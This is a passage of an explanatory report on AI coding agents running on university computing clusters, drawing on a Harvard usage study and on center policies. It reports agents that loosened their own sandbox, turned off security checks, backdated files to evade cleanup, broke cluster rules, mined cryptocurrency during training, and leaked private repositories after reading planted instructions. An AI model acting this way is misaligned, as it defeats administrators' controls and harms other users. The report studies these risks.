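Even if ROME's developers are right, they observed the model during training, when reinforcement learning makes a model try many actions, including some that no developer would accept in a finished product. A researcher who starts Claude Code on a cluster is using a released model, whose developers have had a chance to find such behavior and train it away, as ROME's developers tried to do. The case therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a released agent is to start mining unprompted. It is more relevant to researchers who train their own agents on a cluster, because their jobs may combine GPUs, reinforcement learning and many commands that nobody reviews.

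According to *Beyond Direct Access* (2026), outsiders with no credentials can persuade released agents to consume their owners' computing power.

Alibaba's developers had noticed nothing in their training measurements before a firewall alerted them to the behavior. Zou says that clusters do little or no monitoring of network traffic. If so, the same behavior on a compute node with internet access could continue until it slowed other people's work or used up a group's allocation.

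If an agent started mining cryptocurrency, the job records would point to the account holder. The researcher in the NSF case lost his access even though he said he had only been running tests. A biologist whose agent had mined without her asking would probably need the agent's own log to show this, because the cluster's records rarely distinguish the agent's commands from hers.

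## How do AI agents use clusters today?

Computing centers now teach researchers to use agents for routine work around their computations. In *Coding Agents at CHPC*, a talk for users of the University of Utah's computing center, Claridge suggests having an agent find out why a job failed, watch the logs, rename batches of files and choose job settings that don't waste a group's allocation. An agent can also write a first draft of an analysis script in minutes instead of hours. Researchers can run an agent inside a job to repeat a task across a large body of code, according to *coding agents*, a page in Stanford University's cluster guide.

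*Hello Computer* (Lentner, 2026) shows an agent at Purdue carrying out a whole task. The researcher asked it to simulate objects moving under one another's gravity, bring back the output and explain what happened. The agent asked which group of compute nodes to use, then copied the program to the cluster, wrote and submitted the job script, waited through an 11-minute run and analyzed the results.

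### What researchers gain

Liu, Herath and Petersen (2026), in *ASCEND*, ran Claude Code on a laptop and let it work over SSH on NCShare, a research cluster in North Carolina. One task was to speed up a published program of nearly 12,700 lines that simulates landslides and similar flows. The program could use only one processor core. The researchers required the new version's output to match that of a single-core version bit for bit. The agent measured where the program spent its time, rewrote ten loops to run on several cores at once, and cut a production run from about twelve hours to about two. The comparison also exposed two defects in the original program, one of which erased part of the front of the flow and changed the results. The researchers reported both to the program's developers.

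The agent saved waiting time but not computing time. On a shorter test, the original program took 712 seconds on one core, while the new one took 118 seconds with eight threads, which would normally occupy eight cores. The new program was therefore six times as fast but used about a third more core time.

In another test, Liu and colleagues planted a fault in a program that used two GPUs. The job failed after just under three minutes, and a corrected job started 29 seconds after the failure appeared in the log. The researchers supervised the agent and did not keep transcripts of its sessions, so nobody else can check how much of the repair was the agent's own work.

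Other groups have used agents to rewrite old scientific software, a task researchers often put off because it takes months of skilled work. *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* (2026) describes how 56,448 lines of GAMESS, a chemistry program, were converted to a newer version of Fortran. Every converted file reproduced the published test outputs to the last printed digit. In *Structuring agentic AI for HPC code modernization* (2026), Marinov and Sfiligoi of the San Diego Supercomputer Center report converting a physics program of roughly 60,000 lines from Fortran to C++ in a few months. The AI tools were inadequate on their own but worked well once the two researchers supplied handmade examples, made sure the program always compiled, and limited the work done in each session.

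The largest gains in speed come from redesigning a computation. In *Is manual software optimization a thing of the past?* (2026), agents sped up three scientific computations, in the best case by about a hundredfold over the fastest existing tool. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues) collects eight projects, mostly in biology. One project combined 15 quality checks on genetic data into a single program and cut their total running time from more than 15 hours to under 15 minutes, with equivalent numerical output. That paper's lead authors work for OpenAI, which sells Codex, and each project's contributors reported their own results.

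Nearly all of these projects had a reliable way to check the agent's work, such as an older program's output. The OpenAI collection reports that an agent's own judgment that it had finished was unreliable, and in seven of the eight projects people spent most of their effort on checking. Claridge warns that without a reliable check, an agent may misunderstand what the researcher is trying to find out and still write commands that run.

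Results also differ between agents. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested how well two agents could rerun the analyses in 54 published papers. Claude Code completed 93.4 percent of the tasks correctly and Codex completed 62.1 percent, partly because Codex had more trouble with code written for someone else's computer. Newer models have since replaced both models tested.

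### How the Harvard study told agents from people

People who write up a project they did with an agent have usually had some success. Zheng and colleagues instead measured activity across Harvard's whole cluster for 26 days in the summer of 2026, when its users consumed 35.7 million CPU-hours and 724,120 GPU-hours.

The researchers combined scheduler records with monitoring data from the login nodes. The scheduler records showed jobs, the nodes they ran on and how heavily they used the GPUs. On the login nodes, one monitor listed all running programs every five minutes, and another checked five times a second for programs started by a known harness or a terminal session. From the second monitor's records, the researchers could reconstruct what an agent or a person did during a session.

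Zheng and colleagues separated agents from the people whose accounts they shared by tracing each program back through the programs that had started it. They labeled a program as an agent's if this chain included a harness such as Claude Code, and as a person's if it led back to a terminal session with no harness in between. They left out all other programs.

The researchers note that agent users and other users are different populations, which may explain some of the differences between them. They also note that their monitor, which checks five times a second, misses programs that start and finish between two checks. They do not expect this to bias the results, though it probably leads them to undercount agents' commands, since agents run so many brief ones.

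### Who uses the cluster, and how fast

Users who ran agents made up 19.5 percent of observed users but accounted for 55.8 percent of job submissions, 29.1 percent of CPU core-hours and 42.7 percent of GPU-hours. The average agent user therefore submitted about five times as many jobs as the average user without an agent, and used 1.7 times as much CPU time and three times as much GPU time. Agent users' jobs each used about a third as much CPU time on average. Claude Code had the most users and jobs, but people also ran Codex, Cursor and Copilot, so the pattern does not come from a single product.

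During a session, agents issued a median of 3.53 commands per minute and people issued 0.17, or about one every six minutes. This 20.8 to 1 ratio overstates the difference in work done. A person may open a file in an editor and spend half an hour changing it, which the monitor records as one command. An agent makes the same changes through a series of short commands that each read or alter a few lines.

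The time between attempts is a better guide to how much agents speed up research. Zheng and colleagues looked at cycles in which a person or agent submitted a job, inspected the results, edited something and submitted again. The median cycle took agents 16.3 minutes and people 30.1. Agents were faster mainly at quick fixes, finishing 37.5 percent of cycles within ten minutes, compared with 24.7 percent for people. Within three hours the figures were nearly equal, at 91.3 and 88.8 percent.

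The paper reports that agents also kept working through nights and weekends, when their users had gone home. The median agent process had been running for 7.5 days, about twice the median for processes run by people. Some agents edited a manuscript between job submissions and started further computations as new results came in.

### Deletions and broken rules

Zheng and colleagues counted three kinds of commands that can destroy work. Each average below covers only those who used that kind of command at least once.

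| Command | Run by | Times | Users | Average per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete files without asking for confirmation | Agents | 23,655 | 235 | 100.7 |
| | People | 5,458 | 306 | 17.8 |
| Stop a running program | Agents | 5,612 | 140 | 40.1 |
| | People | 24 | 8 | 3.0 |
| Discard unsaved changes to a code project | Agents | 1,726 | 209 | 8.3 |
| | People | 141 | 31 | 4.5 |

Many of these commands were probably harmless. The paper counts an agent's removal of its own temporary files the same way as the deletion of a month of results. Agents also run more commands of nearly every kind. Their forced deletions outnumbered people's by 4.3 to 1, which is far less than the difference in how fast they run commands, so the table does not show that an agent's typical command is more dangerous than a person's. The difference in stopped programs is much larger, but people can stop a program with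 a keystroke that the monitor would not record as a command. Either way, an ordinary account can stop only its own programs.

Deletion is more worrying when a script names the directory through a variable, a placeholder that an earlier step is supposed to fill in. If the variable is empty, the command may try to delete a much larger part of the filesystem. This happened in 3.5 percent of the uses of one deletion command. File permissions would protect most of other people's data, but not shared project directories that the user can write to. The researchers do not say how many commands this was or whether anyone lost files.

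Agents also weakened protections that kept them from finishing a task. After a permission error, some let every user on the cluster read and change a file. Others turned off the check that a website is genuine, ran downloaded scripts without inspecting them, retried a command with administrator rights or loosened their own sandbox. Zheng and colleagues give no counts for these actions, so their evidence shows that agents do these things but not how often. They counted 127 exposed API keys, which programs use as passwords for online services.

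Some agents broke the cluster's rules to get work done. Besides the computations on login nodes and the open server mentioned earlier, agents used a node's memory as storage and changed the dates on old files to keep the center's automatic cleanup from removing them. They also ran full-scale work on nodes that the center reserves for short tests. Using those nodes is not wrong in itself, and an example in the Kempner Institute's guide has users start an agent there.

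*SC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026), a blog post about the year's main supercomputing conference, attributes agents' heavy use of shared machines to how developers trained the models. The models learned from people working on laptops and practiced in sandboxes that nobody else was using, so they never had to consider other users. This is Lockwood's explanation, not a finding of the Harvard study, but it fits the behavior, since a program that takes up the whole processor is no problem on a laptop.

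People break these rules too, which is why centers had them before agents arrived. Lentner argues that agents make mistakes faster, but not larger ones, because quotas and file permissions limit an agent just as they limit its user. That is true of any single mistake, but Lentner also notes that an agent could use up a group's allocation within hours, and a user who comes back the next morning would be too late to stop it.

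### What agents learn from a failed job

Agents were more careful than people when resubmitting jobs that had run out of memory. Such a job will usually fail again if it is resubmitted with the same memory request, which wastes the time of everyone waiting. Agents resubmitted with the same request after 3 percent of these failures, and people did so after 40 percent. An agent reads the error message and changes the request, while a person may not look at the log or may hope the failure was a fluke.

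The improvement does not last beyond the session. Among agent users who had failures, 57 percent saw the same failure on a separate occasion, a median of 9.1 hours later. A new session starts without memory of the previous one, so the agent has to work out the cause again. People also forget, but Zheng and colleagues give no corresponding figure for them, so it is unclear whether agents are more prone to repeating failures.

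### Do agents cause the difference?

The researchers who adopt agents may be those who already ran the most jobs. Someone who trains machine-learning models all day has more reason to install Claude Code than someone who submits one simulation a month, and would have used many GPU-hours anyway. The Harvard totals therefore measure how much agent users consume, but not how much of that use agents added. Comparing scheduler records from before and after each user's first agent session would help separate the two, but Zheng and colleagues do not report this comparison.

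A few very active users could also account for much of the total. At the computing center of IN2P3, France's institute for nuclear and particle physics, one of the 945 users who submitted jobs in 2024 submitted 27.9 percent of the 44.7 million jobs, according to *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026). That is about 34,000 jobs a day, so a script must have submitted them. An agent user with the same share at Harvard would account for half of the agent users' 55.8 percent. Zheng and colleagues do not report how evenly the submissions were spread.

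Their paper attributes the 55.8 percent to "users running coding agents" in some places and to agents in others. If the figure covers everything those users submitted, it includes jobs they submitted by hand, and the agents' own share is smaller.

Other gaps in the data probably make agents look less common than they are. The monitors that recognized agents ran only on login nodes, but the Kempner Institute tells its researchers, who use the same cluster, to run agents on compute nodes. A laptop agent like the one Liu and colleagues used would also be hard to spot, because its harness never runs on the cluster. Aalto University's *AI Agents on HPC* describes researchers who use an agent only on their own computer. If they then submit the agent's code by hand, the study would count the job as a person's.

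These problems affect the totals more than the figures on how agents work. Heavy users may type faster than occasional users, but they are very unlikely to type 20 times as fast. The memory comparison starts from jobs that have already failed, so it does not depend directly on how many jobs each group ran. However, experienced users might correct such errors more often with or without an agent.

No other center appears to have published a comparable measurement. The nearest adoption figure comes from a May 2026 survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists by Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers, which found that 20 percent had adopted a coding agent, according to the blog post *agentic scientist*. This is almost the same as Harvard's 19.5 percent, but the survey covered a different population, did not ask specifically about clusters, and relied on volunteers.

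At the conference where the Harvard team presented its results, Lockwood, who works for a storage vendor, got the impression that other centers had been caught off guard when researchers started running Claude Code and Codex on clusters on their own. In Lockwood's account, some of the most sophisticated centers were the least prepared, while some midsize ones, whose users tend to be less experienced, had dealt with agents the most.

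## Can agents overload the scheduler and other shared services?

Quotas and fair-share divide a cluster's processors and storage among its users, but they do much less to protect the few services that every job depends on. In Slurm, one central program handles every submission, cancellation and check on whether a job has started. Programs find and open files on the shared filesystem through metadata servers, which track where files are and who may open them. Everyone who logs in shares the processors of a few login nodes. A user who keeps any of these services busy slows down other people, even those whose own jobs are small and cause no trouble.

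A scheduler can easily handle the average load. Slurm has run 500 simple jobs per second for sustained periods, according to the *High Throughput Computing Administration Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm. The 7.1 million jobs in the Harvard study averaged about three per second. Bursts of requests cause problems because the scheduler has to answer them while it decides which jobs to start. To answer a request, it usually has to lock some of its records so that they don't change partway through, and the part of the program that starts jobs needs the same locks. Each extra request can therefore delay everyone's jobs a little.

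Ordinary users were accidentally overloading schedulers before agents became common on clusters. Chris Samuel, an administrator quoted in *speed / efficiency of sacct vs. scontrol* (Laehnemann, 2023), wrote that repeated status checks can "really damage scheduling performance" on a large, busy system, and that his team had often had to track down the users responsible. In *Slurm operations*, the physics department of the Technical University of Denmark (DTU Physics) writes that users commonly "bombard" the scheduler with many requests per second. Another administrator, quoted in *Rate-limiting sbatch and srun* (Samuel, 2022), described users who occasionally wrote a faulty script that sent thousands of requests per second.

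### How much of the load comes from agents?

The Harvard study found that agents make more work for the scheduler with each job they submit.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler queries per submitted job | 3.18 | 1.87 |
| Jobs canceled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Median gap between cancellations | 3.2 minutes | 32.5 minutes |
| Jobs finished within one minute | 32.7% | 9.3% |
| Jobs finished within five minutes | 55.9% | 53.9% |

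Zheng and colleagues think agents use the queue for trial and error, often canceling a job after seeing its first output and then submitting a corrected one. This adds many very short jobs, although the difference between agents and people almost disappears by five minutes. The scheduler has to queue, place, start and clean up after a job whether it runs for twenty seconds or two days. This kind of turnover had already frequently raised the load on the scheduler at Harvard's computing center.

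Agents also tend to check on a job in a loop until it finishes, while a person may submit it and come back later. Still, most of the commands people run on Harvard's cluster are scheduler commands, mainly to see whether a job is done.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the checking is due to agents. Out of every 100 submissions, agents account for 55.8 and people for 44.2, so the numbers of queries are:

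Agents: 55.8 × 3.18 ≈ 177

People: 44.2 × 1.87 ≈ 83

Agents therefore send about 177 of 260 queries, or 68 percent. If they checked on their jobs only as often as people do, the total would be 187, so their extra checking increases the number of queries by about 39 percent. Even without the extra checking, they would send more than half of the queries because they submit more than half of the jobs.

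The estimate assumes that the share of submissions and the number of queries per job are based on the same way of counting jobs. They may not be, because a job array is a single request that starts many nearly identical jobs, and Zheng and colleagues count an array once in some figures and once per job in others. They do not specify which count they used for the queries. The 55.8 percent may also include some jobs that people submitted by hand. The estimate also treats all queries alike, though some require far more work from the scheduler than others.

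An average also hides the users most likely to cause trouble, those who submitted the most jobs. Among them, agents sent up to 14 times as many queries per job as people did. Zheng and colleagues expect the load to grow faster than the number of jobs, because more jobs need checking and agents check each one more often. A slow queue could make this worse, since an agent that checks at fixed intervals makes twice as many checks on a job that waits twice as long. But the study compares agents with people over a single period, so it does not measure how the load grows.

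### File searches and login nodes

Researchers usually know where their files are, but an agent starting a new session often has to look for them and may go through a whole directory tree to avoid missing something. At Harvard, agents went through whole directory trees 7.9 times as often per user as people did. They also ran 6.7 times as many searches through the text of all the files in a tree.

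Such a search can put a heavy load on the metadata servers while moving very little data. A program lists the files in a directory, then typically sends further requests about each one, and on some systems every request is a separate trip across the network. Several agents searching large directories at once can generate millions of requests. Cluster storage is built mainly for computations that read large files from beginning to end. Agents often read a long file in pieces instead, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at a time.

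For every 100 jobs submitted, agents ran about 433 commands that read or edited files, and people ran about 15. That ratio exaggerates the difference in load, because a whole editor session again counts as one command. This affects the figures for directory searches less, but those figures leave out the size of the directories. Searching one project's folder adds little load, while a search from the top of the shared storage may cover millions of files.

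The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) warns in *Using Agentic Coding Assistants* that searching a large directory tree creates a metadata "storm" that slows the filesystem for everyone. It gives users a sample instruction file that tells an agent never to search from the shared top-level directories and to limit search depth. The file is easy to adopt, but it works only if the agent follows it. NCAR also warns about agents that generate tens of thousands of files, and recommends keeping no more than 2,000 to 3,000 files in a directory.

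Login nodes have less capacity to spare than users may expect. A draft of the *AI agent guide* for users of the European supercomputer LUMI calculates that when 100 people are active on a login node, each has the equivalent of about one core and 10 GB of memory. That is much less than a recent laptop offers. The agent harness itself needs little computing power or memory, but NCAR has found that agents readily start long compilations, test suites and data downloads wherever they are running.

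Some of those programs keep running after the researcher has finished. In *ExCL August Meeting 2026* (2026), Oak Ridge National Laboratory told users of one of its research systems that Claude tends to start additional agents and long-running jobs that can continue after the user closes Claude. LUMI's draft attributes many cases of slow login nodes to leftover processes, including those from remote code editors, so here too agents add to an existing problem.

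Centers can limit each user's total consumption on a login node, regardless of how many agents the user is running. In March 2026 Southern Methodist University announced a cap of four cores per user. Programs slow down once a user exceeds 14 GB of memory, and the system terminates them above 16 GB, according to SMU's *HPC Maintenance, Spring Break 2026 (March 17-19)* (2026). The Oak Ridge system allows only 1.5 GiB, which is too little for a popular code editor's remote server with extensions, so users of that editor have to connect to another machine. Case Western Reserve University now considers login nodes unsuitable for agents, according to *HPC good conduct*.

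### Two overloads in 2026

A single request crashed the scheduler of Cannon, Harvard's cluster, at about 4:30 on a Friday afternoon. A user had asked for a large amount of data from the accounting database, where Slurm keeps records of past jobs. According to FAS Research Computing's *Cannon cluster down*, the machine hosting the database ran out of memory, which brought down the scheduler. IsDown's *Cannon cluster down* (2026), a copy of the center's updates on an outage-tracking site, dates the crash to May 29, about six weeks before the Harvard study began collecting data.

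The outage lasted 52 minutes. FAS Research Computing then listed the cluster as running with degraded performance until Monday morning, and it gives the length of the whole incident as 66 hours and 24 minutes. The scheduler was accepting new jobs for nearly all of that time. As a temporary fix, the center limited users to querying one day of records at a time. It later raised the limit to seven days, so a user who wants a month of records now has to make several requests.

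FASRC asked users to request only the information they need and to make sure that any agents they run "limit their queries appropriately". The center was therefore concerned about agents, but it does not blame one, and a person could just as well have sent the request.

The other case occurred on chip, a cluster at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. In *chip SLURM Job Queueing Issue*, Ballantine (2026), who administers the system, told users on Monday, August 3, that more than 9,000 simultaneous submissions had overwhelmed the scheduler over the weekend, leaving jobs stuck in the queue indefinitely with no reason shown. Staff stepped in to get all the jobs scheduled, and none were lost. Ballantine does not mention agents, how long the jobs were stuck, or whether one user or several had submitted them. He links to a video about the internet joke "over 9000", so the number may not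 be exact.

LUMI's draft guide prohibits programs from checking on jobs every few seconds, because this can slow the scheduler for everyone or even make it "totally unresponsive". It says that "accidents like this have happened in the past", but doesn't give dates or attribute them to agents. It also says that the center has temporarily blocked users until they could prove they had corrected their tools. LUMI's published guide warns against aggressive queries and advises against running more than one agent, but omits the remark about past accidents.

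An agent or a badly written script could easily have caused any of these overloads, since each required only the permissions of an ordinary account. The Harvard figures suggest that agents make such accidents more likely, but none of these centers has publicly traced an overload to an agent.

### Limits on requests and jobs

A center can limit how quickly each user sends requests to the scheduler. Slurm has offered this since version 23.02, but a center has to switch it on. Each user gets a bucket of tokens, and each request uses one. According to SchedMD, the bucket holds 30 tokens by default and gains two every second. A user can therefore send 30 requests in a burst and then about 120 per minute. Once the bucket is empty, Slurm makes the user's command wait a second.

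The limit of 120 requests per minute should rarely affect a typical agent at Harvard, which issued 3.53 commands of all kinds per minute. Even 30 such agents under one account would stay below the limit if each command sent only one request. The limit is aimed at loops that send requests without pausing. It would not have prevented the Harvard crash, which took only one request, so FASRC limited how much data a request could cover.

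Such limits can also hold up ordinary research. In *RPC rate limit support* (an RPC is a request from one program to another), Nielsen (2023) told SchedMD that some users at the Technical University of Denmark had complained that submitting jobs had become unacceptably slow. Their software needed to submit 500 to 1,000 jobs at once. In the log Nielsen quoted, Slurm was accepting about two jobs every five seconds from one user, so 500 jobs would have taken about 20 minutes. Job arrays would have avoided the problem, but the users found them very difficult to add to their software.

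Nielsen had already tried to loosen the limit. After he restarted the scheduler, the limit slowed users much less often, so some of the delay may have come from settings that had not taken effect. He also asked which settings would let each user submit a given number of jobs per second. A SchedMD engineer replied that there was no easy equivalent and that no setting suited every center. As of late 2023, the limit was also the same for all users, according to *RPC rate limiting for different users* (Nielsen, 2023), so a center could not raise it only for, say, a web service that submits jobs for many people.

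Slurm can also limit the number of jobs. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* distinguishes a limit on running jobs from a limit on submitted jobs. When a user reaches the running limit, Slurm still accepts new jobs but makes them wait. This keeps one person from taking all the processors, but the scheduler still has to track every job in the queue. When a user reaches the submission limit, Slurm refuses new jobs until earlier ones finish. This protects the scheduler better, but it can interrupt a program that was not written to handle a refusal.

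Centers set very different limits on jobs per user. Harvard allows 10,100, according to FAS Research Computing's *Running Jobs*, while Michigan State University allows 1,000 queued or running, according to ICER's *Job policies*. One Harvard user could submit more jobs than the number that overwhelmed the Maryland scheduler. How many jobs a scheduler can safely handle depends on its hardware and settings, and a per-user limit protects it less if many users submit jobs at once.

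These limits work poorly when one person runs several agents. Suppose the biologist has one agent watching a long run, another testing a script and a third analyzing results. Slurm treats all three as the same user. If one gets stuck in a loop and uses up her tokens, the other two have to wait, and so does the biologist when she logs in to investigate. If the center triples the limit for three agents, one faulty agent can send three times as many requests. Slurm can also set job limits for a whole research group, but then a single agent can use up the entire lab's allowance.

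Zheng and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the filesystem, where centers can limit how much a user stores but have little control over how many lookups the user makes. Each command an agent runs is a new process, so a per-process limit would not restrain the agent as a whole. A per-account limit would apply to all of a user's agents combined, and one low enough to stop a metadata storm could also slow a legitimate computation running on many nodes. They add that an agent may retry when delayed, which increases the load. The system would have to give the agent an instruction it can act on, either to wait or to combine its requests.

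Some centers intercept excessive requests before they reach the scheduler. Samuel's *Rate Limiting of RPC calls* describes a limiter that runs on the user's side and keeps its counts in files there. Samuel intended it to catch accidents and acknowledges that users could work around it. It may be less adequate for agents, since Zheng and colleagues saw some agents bypass other restrictions to finish a task.

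### Notifications and test queues

Agents would not need to keep checking on a job if the cluster notified them when it finished. Slurm can already send email notifications, but FASRC warns that a user with thousands of jobs can clog the mail system and delay everyone's notifications. Slurm can also start one job automatically when another finishes. FASRC recommends this over repeated checking, but advises against chains of more than two or three levels because they slow the scheduler significantly.

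Another option is to answer status checks from a copy of the scheduler's records. Paul Edmon, who works at Harvard's center, described such a system in *Rate Limiting of RPC calls* (Edmon, 2021). The copy updated every 30 seconds, so users saw slightly old information but put less load on the scheduler. Slurm now offers a separate cache for basic job-status queries. Samuel recommended sending users' checks to the accounting database instead. This relieves the scheduler but puts more load on the database, which ran out of memory at Harvard in 2026. Edmon had recommended running the database and the scheduler on the same server because it could improve performance, but then a database that uses up the server's memory can take the scheduler down too.

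Zheng and colleagues propose a monitoring service that would track all jobs and notify agents of important changes, replacing many separate checks with one. They caution that a notification might leave out context an agent needs. For example, an agent watching for early signs that a simulation is going wrong needs to see the output while the job is still running. The researchers have not tested such a service and present its design as an open problem.

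Agents also submit many short trials, and their work is delayed if these have to wait in the main queue. Harvard has a 20-node test queue, and jobs there do not count against a group's fair-share. Each user can have at most five jobs in it, with a 12-hour limit. Agents sent 1.07 percent of their jobs to the test queue, compared with 0.29 percent for people, so most of the agents' very short jobs must have run elsewhere.

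If a center gave all short jobs priority, an agent could split a long computation into many small pieces to get faster service, which would increase the scheduler's work. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the scheduler should identify genuine trials, limit their size and withdraw priority from users who abuse it, but they don't say how it would recognize a genuine trial. In 2021, Edmon advised submitting jobs that run for more than ten minutes, because shorter ones keep the scheduler busy starting and stopping them. More than half of the jobs that agents submitted at Harvard in 2026 finished in less than five minutes.

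## How do agents expose passwords, keys and research data?

An agent can also cause harm by leaving a password or key where other people can read it. This can happen during an ordinary task, such as downloading a dataset, and the user may never notice because the task succeeds.

### The secrets in a researcher's account

The biologist's home directory probably contains several files that work like passwords. Her SSH key gives access to the cluster and any other computer that accepts it. The intruders of 2020 used such keys to move between European computing centers.

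A researcher may also have an access token for a code host, a website such as GitHub that stores programs and their change history. The token lets software read or change her projects without her password. The permissions she gave it determine what a stranger could do with it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an incident in which a single token covered every project its owner could reach. An agent using that token followed instructions planted in a public project and published the contents of private ones.

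A key for a commercial model lets software send requests to the provider and charge them to the key's owner. Anyone who finds such a key can use it, because the key does not prove who is using it, according to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*. A harness may also store a login. Harvard's Kempner Institute tells users that Claude Code saves its login in the home directory, and that this login works from every node.

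Some research data come with a data use agreement, a contract that limits who may see the data and for what purpose. FASRC makes the account holder responsible if an agent breaches the agreement. The biologist can cancel and replace a lost key, but she cannot take back data that someone has copied.

### Commands, logs and job scripts

An agent can expose a token by writing it into a command, such as one that downloads a private dataset. Where the cluster lets users list one another's running programs, anyone logged in to the same node can read the whole command while it runs. Zheng and colleagues warn that the same can happen when an agent puts a token in the web address of a code project it is copying. Agents also write short programs directly into commands, and LUMI cautions that other users may see those too. Unpublished code can leak this way even if it contains no password.

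Other copies remain after the command finishes. The shell keeps a history of typed commands, and job scripts, logs and files in which a program has recorded all its settings stay on shared storage. Other users can read these if the permissions allow it. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* warns that agents readily create scratch files and logs, and tells users to keep sensitive data out of places that everyone can read. At Harvard, some agents made files readable by every user after a permission error, though Zheng and colleagues do not say whether any of those files contained secrets.

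Agents also tend to copy secrets to new places. They print the commands they run, read the logs and add the output to the prompt, so a token used in one command can reach the model's provider. The agent may later write the token into a new file or a code project. Claude Code saves its conversations in the user's home directory so that the user can resume them, which creates another copy of anything the agent read.

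Even a careful user may be unable to delete every copy of an exposed password or key. Purdue RCAC, for example, routinely archives the contents of job scripts, including any passwords or keys in them. MIT CSAIL tells users to treat any exposed key or password as compromised. Replacing it is safer than trying to find every copy.

### The 127 keys at Harvard

Zheng and colleagues report that 127 API keys were exposed on Harvard's cluster in about three weeks. They give the figure in a passage about agents leaking credentials, but do not say how they found the keys or whether agents exposed all of them. It is also unclear how many people owned the keys and whether any were counted more than once.

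The researchers do not report whether anyone misused a key or how many of the keys still worked. Ganesan cites a survey of public GitHub projects that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files connecting agents to outside tools, of which only 2,117, about 9 percent, were valid. The share of valid keys at Harvard could be much higher if the researchers found them in running commands, since people and agents seldom run commands with keys that have stopped working.

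There is no comparable figure for people working without agents, who also paste tokens into commands and leave them in scripts. The GitHub survey counted 28.65 million newly leaked secrets in 2025, but Ganesan does not say how many came from agents. The survey also found 81 percent more leaked secrets for AI services than the year before. Growing use of AI could explain this increase even if users were no less careful.

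The Harvard count may also understate the number of exposed secrets, because it covers API keys but not SSH keys, passwords or research data, and the monitors that recognized agents ran only on login nodes. The study shows that about six keys a day were exposed on a working cluster, but not that agents expose more of them than people do.

### What the agent sends to the model's provider

An agent whose model runs in a company's cloud has to send part of what it reads to that cloud. According to CARC, the harness encrypts what it sends and does not upload the whole project. Encryption protects the data in transit, but the provider still receives it.

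Users do not choose each file or message that an agent sends to its provider. Aalto University compares an agent to a chatbot, except that "you do not control what is sent". It also says that starting an agent in a project directory does not necessarily keep it out of the home directory, where keys may be stored. According to Aalto, providers may keep what they receive, for up to five years with Claude and 30 days with OpenAI. CARC notes that the terms depend on the provider and account type.

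Harvard permits cloud agents on its cluster only for Level 1 data, which means public or invented material, unless the user's school has an agreement with the provider that covers more. Most unpublished code, data and results are Level 2, according to the Kempner Institute's guide. Without such an agreement, the biologist could not ask a cloud agent to fix a script for an unpublished study. Zheng and colleagues saw agents editing manuscripts on the same cluster, but do not report whether agreements covered that work.

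MIT sorts data into three risk classes. Researchers may send low-risk data to any service and medium-risk data only to Parley, the university's own AI platform. They must never send high-risk data to any model and should not keep it on CSAIL's research systems.

A center would struggle to notice a violation. Li points out that an approved, encrypted request to a model can carry protected data, so monitoring would show only a permitted connection. A hijacked agent could deliberately send data out through the same connection.

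### Results served without a password

Researchers often view results in a web browser, so an agent asked to "serve the results" may start a web server on the cluster. Zheng and colleagues give the example of Jupyter, a program for writing and running code in a browser. The agent may set Jupyter to accept connections from other machines, not just the node where it runs. If the server has no password, people who shouldn't see the results can then reach it.

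Zheng and colleagues do not report how long the open server they found at Harvard ran, or whether an outsider connected to it. They suggest that centers could block such servers by default or require the user's explicit approval. Cutting agents off from the network entirely would be impractical, because agents often need it to fetch data.

### When does using an agent count as sharing a password?

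LUMI's terms of use prohibit users from sharing their credentials or letting anyone else use them to access the machine. LUMI's guide applies this rule to agents. Users may run an agent on LUMI or on their own workstation, even if the workstation holds their SSH keys. They break the rule if they let an agent access LUMI from a system they do not control, such as a chatbot that can run commands on a company's website.

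A LUMI user can break this rule without handing over a key. LUMI also forbids users from starting a server on the cluster that lets an outside agent run commands, but they may let an agent on their own workstation use such a server.

This rule depends on where the harness runs, not where the model runs. When the biologist uses Claude Code on her laptop, a model in a provider's data center proposes the commands, and a web chatbot could use the same model to propose the same ones. But with Claude Code, her key stays on her laptop, where she can stop the harness. If she gives the key to the company's system, she has to trust that system to protect it, and it could still log in after she closes her browser.

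The rule is harder to apply to machines that the user only partly controls. LUMI defines a third-party system as any system other than LUMI or the user's workstation. Taken literally, this rules out an agent on another university's cluster, even if the researcher has an account there and that center permits agents. It also rules out an agent on a rented cloud machine where the researcher has root. An office desktop seems to qualify as the researcher's workstation, but the university's IT department may have more control over it than the researcher does. The guide does not discuss these cases.

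The guide also doesn't say what happens if a permitted agent reads a user's SSH key and sends it to the model's provider along with other files. This could happen even if the user followed the rule about where to run the agent. The guide does tell users to keep secrets out of places an agent can reach, which would prevent this.

Duke University, like LUMI, lets an agent on a laptop connect to its cluster over SSH. NERSC advises against this and prefers that users keep the app on their laptop but run the agent itself on the cluster. NIST objects to both arrangements, warning that an agent running under a person's local account can impersonate that person and has all of the account's access, whoever owns the computer.

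### Keys that expire and a second login step

A key is less dangerous if it expires soon, because a thief who finds an expired key in an old file cannot log in with it. NERSC users enter their password and a one-time code to get an SSH key that lasts 24 hours (NERSC, 2019). The center can also authorize keys that last longer.

A stolen key still gives full access until it expires, and expiry does not limit what an agent can do before then. Short-lived keys are also inconvenient for long tasks. Agents at Harvard often ran for a week or more. An agent running on a laptop and working that long on NERSC's cluster might need its user to fetch a new key every day. NERSC's key service does not cover the other secrets in an account. For example, Claude Code's guide describes a token that is valid for a year, for users who cannot easily log in through a browser.

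A second login factor, such as approving the login on a phone, stops someone who has only the password. At MIT CSAIL, users must approve the first connection this way, and later connections, including the agent's, reuse it. CSAIL recommends this setup because an agent cannot answer the prompt itself. The second factor therefore confirms that the user was present at the start, but not that they approved what the agent did an hour later. An intruder at Berkeley exploited the same weakness in 2010 by adding commands to an open session.

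Failed and expired logins can also cause problems. CSAIL warns that when a login fails, agents often assume the problem is temporary and keep trying. Its system blocks the computer's network address for two minutes and doubles the time with each further block, so the tenth would last about 17 hours. The block also locks out everyone else who shares the address. When a login expires during a long task, an agent might try to log back in with a script that reads the user's password from a file. CSAIL prohibits this because the password would be stored in plain text.

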